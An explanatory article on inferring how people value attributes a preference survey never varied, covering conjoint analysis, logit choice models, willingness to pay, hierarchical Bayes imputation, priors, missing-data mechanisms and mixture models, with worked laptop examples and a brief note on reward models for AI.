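# Inferring how people would value attributes they were never asked about

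## What a preference survey measures and how an attribute can go unasked

Preference measurement means working out from people's choices how much they value a product or policy and each of its features. Companies use it to price new products, transport planners to forecast who would ride a new train line, and health and environmental economists to value things that have no market price. Every study covers a limited list of features, but decisions often depend on a feature outside the list. Someone then has to infer its value from answers to other questions.

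The most widely used method is conjoint analysis. The researcher breaks an option down into attributes, the features on which options differ, and gives each attribute a few levels, the values it can take. Battery life is an attribute of a laptop, and 10 hours is a level. Respondents rate or choose among invented products that combine the levels in different ways. Choosing has become the standard task because it is closer to what people do when they buy, as *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains. Researchers can also estimate preferences from records of real purchases. The elicitation is the survey, experiment or purchase record from which a researcher estimates preferences, and an unasked attribute is one that did not vary in it.

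Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, trace preference surveys to 1931, when the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, combined with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. The economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour in one, and economists mostly ignored the idea for about forty years. Conjoint analysis grew out of mathematical psychology in the 1960s, and its choice-based form dates from 1983.

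### Part-worths, choice probabilities and dollars

The method assumes that a person attaches a utility to each option, a number for how much they value it, and picks the option with the highest. In the usual version, utility is a sum. Each attribute level adds or takes away a fixed amount, its part-worth. Suppose a survey of laptop buyers produced this equation (the numbers are invented):

V = −0.004 × price in dollars + 0.10 × battery life in hours

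Laptop A costs $1,000 and runs for 10 hours, so its utility is −4.0 + 1.0 = −3.0. Laptop B costs $1,050 and runs for 14 hours, so its utility is −4.2 + 1.4 = −2.8, which is 0.2 higher than A's.

Some buyers will pick A all the same, because they like its colour or had a bad experience with B's maker. The random utility model allows for this by adding to V a term for everything the researcher does not observe. The Nobel Prize's *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) describes two readings of that term. Psychologists such as Thurstone took choice itself to be partly random. The economist Daniel McFadden, who gave the model its modern form in 1974, treated each person's choice as determinate and put the randomness down to the analyst's ignorance. If the unobserved terms are independent from one option to the next and follow a distribution called the Gumbel,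 the probability of choosing B is given by the logit formula:

P(B) = exp V(B) / [exp V(A) + exp V(B)]

For the two laptops this gives 55%. A third laptop would add a third term to the denominator. To estimate the part-worths, the researcher uses the same formula to search for the values that would have made the observed choices most probable.

Utility has no natural unit, so researchers usually convert it into money. One dollar is worth 0.004 of utility and one hour of battery life is worth 0.10, so an hour is worth 0.10 / 0.004 = $25. This ratio is the buyer's willingness to pay, or WTP. We can check this by raising B's price to $1,100. Its four extra hours then cost $100, exactly what they are worth to the buyer, and the formula puts the two laptops at 50% each.

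The $25 depends on the form of the equation as well as on the answers. A plain sum cannot represent an hour of battery life being worth more in a laptop light enough to carry around. *Preference Measurement*, a textbook chapter, warns that leaving out such interactions biases the part-worths. Dividing the coefficients gives WTP directly only because price enters the equation linearly. Many models use the logarithm of price instead, so that an extra dollar matters less on a more expensive item. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) points out that the ratio of coefficients then equals WTP only where the price is 1 in the currency used, so it would not give WTP at the price of a real laptop.

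### Why an attribute that never varied has no estimate

Now suppose that every laptop in the survey weighed 1.5 kg. Weight presumably matters to buyers, so give it a part-worth of w per kilogram. A's utility becomes −3.0 + 1.5w and B's becomes −2.8 + 1.5w. The difference is still 0.2. In the logit formula the factor exp(1.5w) multiplies the top and every term on the bottom, and it divides out:

P(B) = exp(−2.8) exp(1.5w) / {[exp(−3.0) + exp(−2.8)] exp(1.5w)} = 55%

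The model predicts the same probabilities for every question in the survey whether w is 0, −1 or an implausible +50, so all three values fit the answers equally well. A bigger sample does not help, because each additional answer is also equally probable under every w.

Bliemer and Rose make the same point in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can estimate a parameter. In a logit model, the information a question provides about an attribute's parameter depends on how far each option's level of that attribute is from the average level in the question. If all the options have the same level, that distance is zero and the question provides no information about the parameter. Weight therefore has to vary within a question, not just between questions. A question with two 1.5 kg laptops followed by one with two 2 kg laptops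 provides no information about w, because weight cancels out within each question.

Some software checks for this mistake. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* describes a warning that the procedure issues when a variable does not change among the alternatives. The procedure can check only the variables that the analyst entered, so an attribute that nobody thought of raises no warning.

Adding a "none of these" option does not isolate the value people place on weight, because everything else the laptops have in common also separates them from "none". The model combines all of these into an alternative-specific constant, a term for the average effect of everything about an option that the model does not measure. The choices can determine the size of that constant but not how much of it is due to weight.

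The worked example in the OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, a survey on nuclear power in Italy, has a constant of this kind. In 2014, 1,200 people chose between pairs of scenarios for fourth-generation nuclear plants, or chose neither. The scenarios differed in distance from home, waste, emissions, electricity bills and local public investment. About 23% of respondents rejected every scenario they saw, and the constant on "neither" measured overall opposition. That constant combined the effects of everything the plants shared, such as the novelty of the technology, and no analysis of those choices could separate them.

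A forecast has to use some value for w even when the data provide none. Suppose a manufacturer plans a 1 kg laptop with the same price and battery life as a 1.5 kg rival. A model without a weight term is the same as one with w set to zero, and it gives each laptop half the sales. If the true part-worth were −1 per kilogram, the lighter laptop would have an advantage of 0.5 in utility, worth $125, and would take 62% of sales. An analyst who drops weight for lack of data has therefore assumed that w is zero, a value the survey supports no more than −1. Dropping weight does no harm when all the laptops in the forecast weigh the same.

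The same algebra applies to the reward models that AI developers train to score a language model's answers. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that would make those picks probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences, which is the logit formula with two options. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the comparisons therefore fix rewards only up to an added constant, and that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If the two answers in every pair were equally polite, people's picks don't show how much they value politeness, but the trained network will still produce a score for a rude answer.

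### How attributes come to be missing

Researchers leave attributes out of surveys partly because each one multiplies the number of possible questions. In Bliemer and Rose's laptop example, processor, storage and price have three levels each, which makes 27 possible laptops and 729 possible two-laptop questions. Each further three-level attribute multiplies the number of questions by nine. Two of the experiments that Bliemer and Rose reviewed also found noisier answers as the number of attributes went up, and one of them found that the number of attributes mattered more than any other feature of the design. So designers draw up a shortlist from focus groups and earlier studies. Purchase records can leave gaps too. If every laptop on sale had a webcam, researchers can't work out from sales what a webcam is worth to buyers. And some attributes did not exist when the survey went out.

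The cancellation argument applies in full only when no respondent saw the attribute vary. Surveys often provide partial information, and what an analyst has to add depends on which part is missing.

### Other people answered, but this person did not

Surveys often give different people different questions. A designer may show only some attributes in each question, which is called a partial profile, or divide the questions into blocks and give each person one block. The Italian survey divided 64 pairs of scenarios into eight blocks, so each respondent saw eight pairs.

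Suppose the weight of the laptops varied in only half of the questionnaires, and a buyer called Maria received one from the other half. Her answers show how she trades price against battery life but contain nothing about weight. Because hundreds of other people answered questions in which weight varied, her missing answers matter little for a forecast about the average buyer, provided that the questionnaires were assigned at random. For a forecast about Maria, the analyst has to assume that she resembles the other respondents, or at least those who answered the shared questions as she did. Analysts usually apply that assumption with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's part-worths together with their distribution in the population.

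### The attribute was tested, but not at this level

Suppose the survey tested batteries of 8 and 12 hours and found that the longer one added 0.40 to utility, or 0.10 per hour, as in the original equation. The manufacturer wants to price a 20-hour battery. It could estimate the added utility by extending a straight line through the two tested levels. It could also use a curve that rises with the logarithm of battery life (0.987 × ln(hours), measured from its value at 8 hours), which passes through the same two points but flattens gradually.

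| Battery life | Added utility, straight line | Added utility, levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (tested) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 12 hours (tested) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 hours | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| WTP for 20 hours over 12 | $200 | $126 |

The line and the curve fit the survey equally well, but their estimates of the new battery's value differ by $74. If the manufacturer charges $160 more for a 20-hour battery than for a 12-hour one, the line predicts that 54% of buyers will prefer the 20-hour battery, and the curve predicts 47%.

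Testing more levels inside the range helps only a little. Bliemer and Rose note that two levels are enough to estimate a straight line but that a curve needs more. Adding a 10-hour laptop would make it possible to estimate a curve, but at 10 hours the line and the curve differ by only 0.02 in utility, which changes a choice probability by about half a percentage point. Telling them apart would take roughly 40,000 answers to a question that sets a 10-hour laptop against an 8-hour one at the same price. Even that many answers would not rule out some other shapes. For example, buyers who charge overnight may have no use for anything beyond 14 hours. A line that rises until 14 hours and then goes flat matches the straight line at every level up to 12, but it makes the 20-hour battery worth just $50 more than the 12-hour one.

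Some researchers avoid choosing a shape by giving each tested level its own part-worth. *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, a study of how the public values drugs for rare diseases, did this for survival after a statistical test rejected a straight line. This approach is safer inside the tested range but provides no line or curve to extend outside it. *Preference Measurement* calls extrapolation beyond the studied range unsupported. The data alone can't support it, so any support has to come from a reason to believe in one shape over another.

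The driving range of electric cars is a well-studied real case. *Consumer valuation of changes in driving range*, a 2013 meta-analysis, put the average WTP for one more mile at $66 to $75. It also found that an extra mile is worth less the further a car can already go, although most of the studies it pooled used equations that left this decline out. Later researchers have often included it. *Willingness to Pay and Attitudinal Preferences of Indian Consumers for Electric Vehicles* (2021), for example, uses the logarithm of range so that each additional mile counts for less.

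*A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel* (2019) reports that Philadelphians in its study valued an extra mile of range at $212 in a car with a 150-mile range and $64 in a car with a 500-mile range. A second model, with a different assumption about the unobserved term, gives $153 and $46. In both models, the second value is 30% of the first. A model that uses the logarithm of range always produces this ratio, whatever people answer, because 150 is 30% of 500. So people's answers seem to have set the overall level of these values, while the formula set how quickly they fall as range increases.

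To estimate the value of an untested level, the analyst must also assume the shape of the curve that relates levels to value. This works only when the attribute's levels lie on a scale. If the survey showed silver and black laptops and the new one is green, the analyst can't extend a curve from the tested colours to green, and is in much the same position as with a new attribute.

### Nobody answered, but the attribute resembles measured ones

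Suppose the new laptop can gain five hours of charge in ten minutes. No laptop in the survey had fast charging, so its term cancels for every respondent, and no one's answers can be used to estimate how others value it. But the survey did measure how people value battery life, and both features reduce the time people spend next to a socket. An analyst can describe fast charging and the measured attributes with the same descriptors (measurable properties such as minutes saved), then use the known part-worths to predict the missing one.

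Here the analyst assumes that whatever explains the value of the measured attributes also explains the value of the new one, and that the description leaves out nothing buyers care about. A crude version would price five hours of fast charge like five hours of battery life, at $125, even though a fast charge still requires finding a socket. The idea that the two attributes are similar also comes from the analyst, since nothing in the buyers' choices shows it.

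### Nobody answered, and nothing measured resembles it

Now suppose the new feature is a certificate that no forced labour was used to make the laptop. Part-worths for price, battery life and storage give no basis for estimating how much people would value it. Style raises the same problem. *ConjointNet* (2025) observes that conjoint analysis handles explicit attributes such as size and colour but cannot learn what people think of cuteness or comfort.

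Any estimate of an unasked attribute's value has to come from outside the survey, perhaps from studies of other products, an expert's judgement, or a language model trained on a large body of human writing. The analyst then assumes that what holds in that source also holds for these buyers and this product, and cannot test that assumption with the survey's choices. The choices provide only the part-worth of a dollar, which the analyst uses to convert an outside estimate of $40 into 0.16 of utility for the forecast.

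How much the certificate case differs from the fast charger case depends on the choice of descriptors. If the survey had tested a recycled-plastic casing, and one descriptor recorded whether a feature benefits someone other than the buyer, the survey would have measured a feature related to the certificate. A single forecast can also need several of these assumptions. For example, estimating what a buyer would pay for a 20-hour battery when her own questions never varied battery life requires one assumption about how value changes with battery life and another about which other buyers she resembles.

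## Filling one person's gaps from other people's answers

Maria's questionnaire never varied the weight of the laptops, but half of the other respondents chose between lighter and heavier ones. The simplest way to estimate how much Maria cares about weight is to use the average for those respondents. Maria did answer questions about battery life, so hierarchical Bayes (HB) can improve on that estimate if people who care a lot about battery life also tend to care about weight.

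Market researchers began using hierarchical Bayes (HB) in the 1990s to cope with short questionnaires. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, note that respondents often tire after 15 to 20 conjoint questions. That many answers from one person are too few to estimate a dozen or more part-worths with any precision.

### How hierarchical Bayes works

HB keeps the logit formula but gives every person their own list of part-worths, b. Maria's list covers price, battery life and weight. The next layer describes how these lists vary from person to person. In the standard version they follow a normal distribution:

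b ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here μ contains the population's average part-worths. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each part-worth and the covariance of each pair. A positive covariance between battery life and weight savings means that people who value one more than average tend to value the other more too. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

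The top layer is the priors, which describe the values of μ and Σ the analyst considers plausible before seeing the answers. If hundreds of people saw an attribute vary, the prior has little effect on its average part-worth.

No simple formula gives all these quantities at once, so the software estimates them in turn, over and over. Johnson (2000), in *Understanding HB*, describes the version he wrote for Sawtooth Software, the conjoint software company he founded. It starts from rough guesses, such as zero for every average, and then repeats three steps:

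1. Using the current part-worths of all respondents and the current Σ, draw a new μ.
2. Using the part-worths and the new μ, draw a new Σ.
3. Using the new μ and Σ, draw new part-worths for each respondent.

The third step works by trial and error. The software makes a small random change to Maria's part-worths, then calculates how many times as probable the change makes her choices and how many times as common the new part-worths would be in the population described by μ and Σ. It multiplies these two ratios. If the product is above 1, it accepts the change; otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the product. For example, a change that makes her choices 1.5 times as probable but her part-worths half as common has a product of 0.75, so the software accepts it three times out of four.

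After enough rounds, the draws vary within a stable range rather than converging on a single answer, and the width of that range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Analysts discard the early rounds and average the later ones. In a credit-card survey that Allenby and Rossi analysed, the draws became stable after about 6,000 of 20,000 rounds.

The population ratio pulls each person's estimate towards the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. Johnson explains that the estimate stays close to a person's own data when the model fits their choices well, and that the population influences it more when the fit is poor.

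Weight never varied in Maria's questions, so changing her weight part-worth doesn't change the probability of her answers. The first ratio is always 1 for such a change, and only the population ratio matters. Her draws for weight therefore follow the distribution of part-worths that μ and Σ imply for someone with her tastes in price and battery life.

### Calculating a missing part-worth

For a normal distribution there is an exact formula for those implied part-worths. Write a for the attribute that Maria's questions covered and u for the unasked one, and let μ, σ and ρ be the population means, standard deviations and correlation. If her asked part-worth is b_a, then her unasked part-worth has

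mean = μ_u + ρ × (σ_u / σ_a) × (b_a − μ_a)

variance = σ_u² × (1 − ρ²)

Suppose Maria was asked about ten extra hours of battery life but not about a laptop being 0.6 kg lighter. The average buyer values the extra hours at 1.0 and the lower weight at 0.6, which matches the 0.10 per hour and −1 per kilogram used earlier. Across buyers, the two values have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5. Maria values the ten hours at 2.0.

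mean = 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 / 1.0) × (2.0 − 1.0) = 1.0

variance = 0.64 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.48, so the standard deviation is 0.69

Maria values battery life one standard deviation more than average. Since the correlation between valuing battery life and valuing low weight is 0.5, we estimate that she values low weight half a standard deviation more than average. If a dollar is still worth 0.004 to her, her estimated WTP for the lighter laptop rises from $150 to $250.

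Her answers reduce the uncertainty only slightly, from a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.69. A 95% range for her WTP still runs from about −$90 to $590. Two part-worths must have a correlation of at least 0.87 for knowing one to halve the uncertainty about the other.

So far the example has treated Maria's battery part-worth as known exactly, although a dozen choices can only estimate it with error. If her answers alone point to 2.0 with an error variance of 0.5, that error adds to the variance of the asked part-worth in the formula:

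mean = 0.6 + [0.4 / (1.0 + 0.5)] × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.87

variance = 0.64 − 0.4² / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.53, so the standard deviation is 0.73

The 0.4 is the covariance, 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8. The calculation is equivalent to shrinking her battery part-worth from 2.0 to 1.67 and then applying the original formula to that value. With very noisy answers, both results would approach the population's 0.6 and 0.8.

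Most surveys measure several attributes, and HB uses them all. The mean becomes μ_u + Σ_ua Σ_aa⁻¹ (b_a − μ_a) and the variance becomes σ_u² − Σ_ua Σ_aa⁻¹ Σ_au, where Σ_aa is the covariance matrix of the asked part-worths and Σ_ua contains their covariances with the unasked one. More attributes help to the extent that they give different information about the unasked one. If a second asked attribute also had a correlation of 0.5 with weight and none with battery life, knowing both part-worths exactly would reduce Maria's standard deviation to 0.57. If it had a correlation of 0.8 with battery life, her standard deviation would be 0.68, barely lower than with battery life alone.

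### Where the correlations come from

The credit-card survey shows what real correlations can look like. A regional bank that wanted to sell cards outside its home area surveyed 946 of its customers by telephone. Each customer made 13 to 17 choices between two cards that differed in only two attributes, and no one was asked about all the attributes. From the 14,799 choices, Allenby and Rossi estimated 14 part-worths per person and the full covariance matrix.

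Customers who valued a low annual fee more than average also tended to mind an out-of-state bank less, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation for a low interest rate was only 0.18. The part-worth of an out-of-state bank had a standard deviation of 4.0 across customers. For a customer whose part-worth is missing, the conditional-normal formula implies that knowing exactly how much they valued a low fee would reduce that standard deviation to 3.3, while knowing exactly how much they valued a low interest rate would reduce it only to 3.9.

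Even a modest correlation can greatly change a forecast of how many people strongly prefer a product. Of two out-of-state cards, the average customer liked the one with low interest slightly better than the one with a low fee. But the bank was looking for customers with an unusually strong preference, which Allenby and Rossi defined as a net utility above 10. About 7.5% of the distribution for the low-fee card was above 10, compared with 4.5% for the low-interest card, because customers who liked the low fee also tended to tolerate an out-of-state bank. If those two part-worths had been uncorrelated, the low-fee figure would have been roughly 4%.

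An analyst can estimate a correlation like this only if some respondents answered questions about both attributes. In Maria's survey, the questionnaires that varied weight also varied price and battery life. If half of the respondents had traded price against battery life and the other half price against weight, the survey would have measured both averages but not the correlation between battery life and weight. The correlations with price would limit the possible values only slightly. If price sensitivity had a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two, the correlation between those two could be anything from −0.5 to 1.0. An estimate for Maria based on battery life alone could then be anything from 0.2 to 1.4, and the prior on Σ would determine where in that range it fell.

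HB can also use personal characteristics to find people who resemble her. It can let the average part-worths depend on characteristics such as age or income, so a 60-year-old's estimate shrinks towards what other 60-year-olds want. In the credit-card survey, the part-worth of low fixed interest averaged 4.9 and was 1.25 lower for someone 50 years older. Women's part-worth for a low annual fee was 1.3 higher than men's.

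Such differences don't always improve predictions. In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Choice Models*, Goeken, Kurz and Steiner analysed how 4,026 people in five European countries chose among summer tyres. Country had a clear effect on 70 of the 176 part-worth differences they estimated, but adding it to the model left the share of correctly predicted choices at about 52%. These respondents had all answered questions about every attribute, so their own choices already reflected most of what their country could add. Country might help more for someone who wasn't asked about an attribute.

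### If nobody answered, HB returns the prior

Now take the survey in which every laptop weighed 1.5 kg. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any set of part-worths after seeing the answers is proportional to the probability of the answers given those part-worths, multiplied by the prior. If w is the weight part-worth and b stands for all the others,

p(w, b | answers) ∝ P(answers | b) × p(b) × p(w | b)

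The answers appear only in the term P(answers | b), which does not contain w. They can change what the analyst believes about price and battery life, but p(w | b), which links those attributes to weight, comes entirely from the prior. If the prior assumes no correlation between weight and the other attributes, the answers leave the prior for weight unchanged. An analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.5 will get estimates for weight that differ from person to person and look like findings, although no respondent provided evidence for the correlation.

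In Sawtooth Software's widely used software, the default prior for each population average has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, and the default prior variance between individuals is 1, according to the company's *HB Advanced Settings (Applies to Both CBC and ACBC)*. If we ignore the uncertainty about the variance between individuals, a buyer's part-worth for weight would be 0, with a standard deviation of about 10. In the laptop example, that is a WTP of $0, with a standard deviation of about $2,500.

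Reporting only the average would hide this uncertainty, and the average may not even be close to zero. With 500 respondents and these defaults, each round of estimation moves the population average for weight by only about 0.06, but no data pull it back toward zero. After 10,000 rounds, the printed average can easily be 3 units from zero. That is a WTP of $750, and it would change if the analyst ran the software again.

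### How well the filled-in values match the real ones

Researchers can test HB by hiding some answers, estimating the part-worths without them and comparing the results with the estimates from the full data. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) did this in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, randomly deleting some of each person's ratings of complete product descriptions. HB could still recover individual part-worths and the differences between people, even when a person had fewer ratings left than part-worths to estimate, in which case ordinary regression has no unique solution.

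They also worked out mathematically when an analyst should recruit more people instead of asking each one more questions. If different people rate different blocks of products, adding people to each block can make up for shorter questionnaires when estimating how tastes vary across the population. This assumes that people answer equally well however long the questionnaire is. If their answers get worse as it gets longer, the case for short questionnaires is stronger.

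Random deletion makes predictions for individuals less accurate, even though it only reduces the evidence about each attribute and doesn't remove all the evidence about one, as in Maria's case. In a survey Johnson reports, 352 people each answered 18 questions about televisions, choosing among five models each time. He then estimated their part-worths from fewer and fewer of those questions and predicted their choices in nine others.

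| Questions used per person | Individual choices predicted correctly | Average error in predicted market shares (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 66.0% | 3.22 |
| 9 | 60.2% | 3.62 |
| 6 | 55.6% | 3.51 |
| 4 | 51.8% | 4.23 |

Cutting the questionnaire from 18 questions to four added only about one percentage point to the error in market shares, but it lowered accuracy on individuals by 14 points. Four questions per person were still useful, since guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

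#### Hiding part of a long list

MaxDiff surveys are a closer match to Maria's case. In these surveys, people see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. Clients often want to test 80 or more items, too many for anyone to see several times. Express MaxDiff gives each person a random subset of the items, shows each of those a few times and uses HB to fill in the rest. Sparse MaxDiff shows everyone all the items, but perhaps only once each.

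*A Parameter Recovery Experiment for Two Methods of MaxDiff with Many Items* (Chrzan, 2015) compared Express and Sparse MaxDiff using simulated respondents. Chrzan took HB estimates from two real surveys, one with 729 people and 84 items and the other with 200 people and 90 items, and treated them as the respondents' true utilities. He then used those utilities to simulate answers to new Express and Sparse questionnaires, adding enough random error to make the simulated people about as consistent as real ones. He ran HB on the new answers and checked how well the results correlated with the true utilities.

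| Survey and method | Correlation for population averages | Average correlation for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 84 items, Express | 0.985 | 0.684 |
| 84 items, Sparse | 0.993 | 0.752 |
| 90 items, Express | 0.992 | 0.802 |
| 90 items, Sparse | 0.996 | 0.855 |

Both methods recovered the averages almost perfectly. The results for individuals were much weaker, and they probably overstate the accuracy of the filled-in values, because each Express correlation covers the items a person saw as well as the hidden ones. Assigning everyone the population averages would have been a useful baseline. If the averages differ between items as much as people typically differ from the averages, this baseline would have a correlation of about 0.7 with each person's true utilities. Chrzan compared Express only with Sparse, so we can't tell from his figures how much HB improved on the averages.

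One commenter on Chrzan's results had expected Express to win because it provides good information about the items it shows. Maria's example suggests why it didn't. Knowing her battery part-worth exactly left a standard deviation of 0.69 for weight. A direct but poor measurement of weight, with an error variance of 1.0, would leave 0.62, even without using battery life. With correlations of this size, one noisy answer about an attribute can reduce uncertainty more than knowing the exact value of a related attribute.

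#### Hiding half of the attributes

Chrzan (2025), in *Testing Alternative Partial Profile Conjoint Methods*, ran a similar simulation for conjoint analysis. The true part-worths came from 1,000 people who had answered a commercial survey with 20 attributes. He used 600 of them for estimation and kept 400 to test the forecasts. Each simulated respondent answered 12 questions about three products each. The products showed all 20 attributes in one version, a random 10 in another, and the 10 that mattered most to that respondent in a third.

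| Attributes shown | Correlation with true part-worths | Average error in predicted shares (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| Random 10 | 0.96 | 7.2 |
| Each person's 10 most important | 0.96 | 10.1 |

Hiding a random half of the attributes worsened the results very little, which surprised Chrzan. He gives one correlation for each version without separating averages from individuals, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the MaxDiff study. The test of market shares is more informative for a company planning a product because it used choices by people outside the estimation sample. But a good forecast for those 400 people doesn't require good estimates for each of the 600 in the sample.

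#### Simulated and human respondents

Simulated respondents are useful because the researcher knows their true utilities, which nobody knows for a human. But they make choices by the same logit formula that HB uses to analyse them. Their utilities also came from an earlier HB estimation, which had already pulled unusual people towards the average, so they were easier for HB to estimate than the people who answered the original surveys. Simulated people also don't get tired or lose interest. Chrzan adds that a real person may need less effort to judge an item they have seen before, which would favour Express over Sparse. In his later article he suspects that showing 10 random attributes will work less well with humans.

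The tests with human respondents generally favour Sparse. Chrzan recounts that Ralph Wirth and Anette Wolfrath, who introduced both methods in 2012, found that they predicted people's "best" choices about equally well but that Sparse was better at predicting "worst" ones. Chrzan and Peitz (2019), in *Best-Worst Scaling with many items*, asked each person enough questions to fill both a complete survey and one of the short ones. Sparse came closer than Express to the utilities from the complete survey. Orme (2019), in *Sparse, Express, Bandit, Relevant Items, Tournament, Augmented, and Anchored MaxDiff*, also reports that Express has done a bit worse in a variety of tests, and that pooled analysis is the usual choice for it, though some researchers use HB. Chrzan and Orme wrote their papers at Sawtooth, which sells the software for all of these methods, so its caution about filling in individual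 values deserves some credence.

The evidence supports using HB to forecast averages and market shares when the gaps are random. It is much weaker for estimating one person's missing value, and none of these tests reports accuracy on the hidden items alone.

### Choosing how much to shrink

How far HB pulls people towards the average depends partly on the priors. A larger prior variance means assuming bigger differences between people, so HB fits each person's answers more closely. The degrees of freedom setting controls how much weight the prior variance gets. With too little shrinkage, random errors in Maria's battery answers distort her battery estimate and, through the correlation, her weight estimate too.

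Orme and Williams (2016), in *What Are the Optimal HB Priors Settings for CBC and MaxDiff Studies?*, describe how much the choice of priors can affect HB's predictions. An earlier study covered nine surveys that showed only some attributes in each question. In four of them, HB with default priors predicted individual choices worse than a model that gave everyone the same part-worths. In follow-up work on two of those four, stronger shrinkage was enough to make HB predict better than that model. In another survey with little data per person, better priors raised the share of correct predictions from 61.8% to 65.1%.

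Orme and Williams then tested a grid of settings on about 50 commercial datasets by repeatedly holding out some choices and predicting them. The default settings were not the best for any dataset, though for some the difference was small. Surveys with more attributes tended to need more shrinkage. In comparisons on simulated and real data, *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* found that an alternative shrinkage method, which uses machine learning to choose the amount of shrinkage, did better overall than HB with weak priors.

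Held-out choices can guide the settings only for attributes that a person was asked about. To tune the estimates for the other attributes, an analyst would have to leave out all of some people's answers about an attribute and check the predictions for those people.

Allenby and Rossi warn against the related mistake of treating each person's average draw as their true part-worth. In the population, weight part-worths have a standard deviation of 0.8, and about 4% of buyers would pay more than $500 for the lighter laptop. For buyers whose questionnaires never varied weight, the filled-in averages have a standard deviation of only 0.4, even when battery part-worths are known exactly, and only about one buyer in 4,000 appears willing to pay that much. A manufacturer planning an expensive ultralight model would conclude from these averages that it had almost no customers. Running the forecast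 on all the draws, as Allenby and Rossi recommend, restores the missing variation.

### Why the value is missing

The calculations for Maria assumed that her questionnaire was chosen at random. Many surveys instead let respondents say at the start which features matter to them and then ask only about those. In these surveys, a feature's omission is evidence about how much the respondent values it.

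Suppose half of the buyers value the lighter laptop at 1.2 and the other half don't care about weight, so the average is 0.6. If only the first half answer questions about weight, the survey will measure an average of 1.2, and HB will fill in something close to 1.2 for everyone else. Of all the buyers, 63% would choose the lighter of two laptops that differ only in weight, but the model predicts 77%.

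This may partly explain why the third version of Chrzan's simulation had the largest forecasting error. That version hid the attributes each person cared about least. If HB filled in the missing values from people who cared more about those attributes, it would have overstated their importance. Chrzan suggests that adjusting the estimates before forecasting would reduce the error.

Sawtooth Software's *How Missing Items Are Treated* sets out three ways of handling gaps in MaxDiff, and the same reasoning applies to conjoint attributes:

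- **Missing at random.** Chance determined the gap, as in Maria's case. The software adds nothing to the person's data and fills the gap from the population averages and covariances.
- **Missing inferior.** The person dismissed the item as unimportant. The software adds an imaginary threshold item, along with made-up comparisons in which every dismissed item loses to the threshold and every item the person kept beats it. This lowers the person's estimate for the dismissed items and also lowers the population average.
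- **Missing unavailable.** The person could not choose the item. The software fills the gap as if it were random but then replaces the result with a very low value such as −20, so that the person almost never picks the item in a simulated market.

Applying the wrong treatment can seriously distort the estimates. If an analyst treated Maria's random gap as a dismissal, the model would estimate that she cares less about weight than about anything in her questionnaire. The "inferior" treatment is also limited because its made-up comparisons show that a dismissed item falls below a threshold but not how far below, so the prior largely determines the distance.

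Survey designers can avoid some of this by asking people about a few of the items they dismissed. Orme describes surveys that do this, partly to reduce selection bias, while still concentrating on the items each person finds relevant. The analyst then has real answers about dismissed items from some of the people who dismissed them, and these are the right answers to use in filling the gaps for others who dismissed the same items.

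A gap can also depend on something the analyst already knows, such as a person's job. A survey might ask only sales staff about one feature and only accountants about another. Adding job to the model doesn't solve the problem, because no accountant was asked about the first feature. Filling the gap requires assuming that accountants and sales staff who gave similar answers to other questions would also agree on this one.

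### Minorities with distinct tastes

A normal distribution has a single peak, but real populations can contain separate groups. It also predicts a missing part-worth as a linear function of the known ones. Chen et al. (2017) argue in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that preferences often form several clusters, with variation inside each. As Goeken and colleagues explain, a normal model tends to pull estimates for people with unusual tastes towards the overall average, which can hide such groups.

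Suppose that 10% of laptop buyers travel constantly. On average, they value the lighter laptop at 2.4 and the ten extra hours of battery life at 3.0, while the other 90% value them at 0.4 and 0.78. Within each group, people's tastes for battery life and weight vary but are unrelated. With suitable amounts of variation, this population has the same means, standard deviations and correlation as the one in Maria's example. An analyst who looked only at those figures could not distinguish the two populations, but the best estimates for a missing weight part-worth differ between them.

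| Part-worth of battery life | Estimate for weight, normal model | Estimate for weight, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.21 |

The normal model underestimates the value of the lighter laptop by about $200 for a typical traveller, whose battery part-worth is 3.0, and overestimates it for most other people. It also implies that 23% of all buyers would prefer the heavier laptop, because that share of a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8 lies below zero.

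Mixture models address this by combining several normal distributions, one for each group, and estimating how likely each person is to belong to each group. They don't always identify more than one group. In the tyre survey, Goeken and colleagues allowed for up to nine groups, but the estimation kept only one. A more flexible version also ended with one group, but it predicted held-out choices about two percentage points better than standard HB. Goeken and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger shrinkage.

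Standard HB can also handle a population made up of distinct groups when people provide enough data. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* tested both approaches on simulated ratings and found them equally good at recovering individual part-worths, even when the part-worths came from a mixture. But each simulated person gave enough ratings to estimate their part-worths from those ratings alone, so their own answers could correct a wrong assumption about the population. Maria gave no answers about weight, so her estimate depends much more on the assumed shape of the population distribution.

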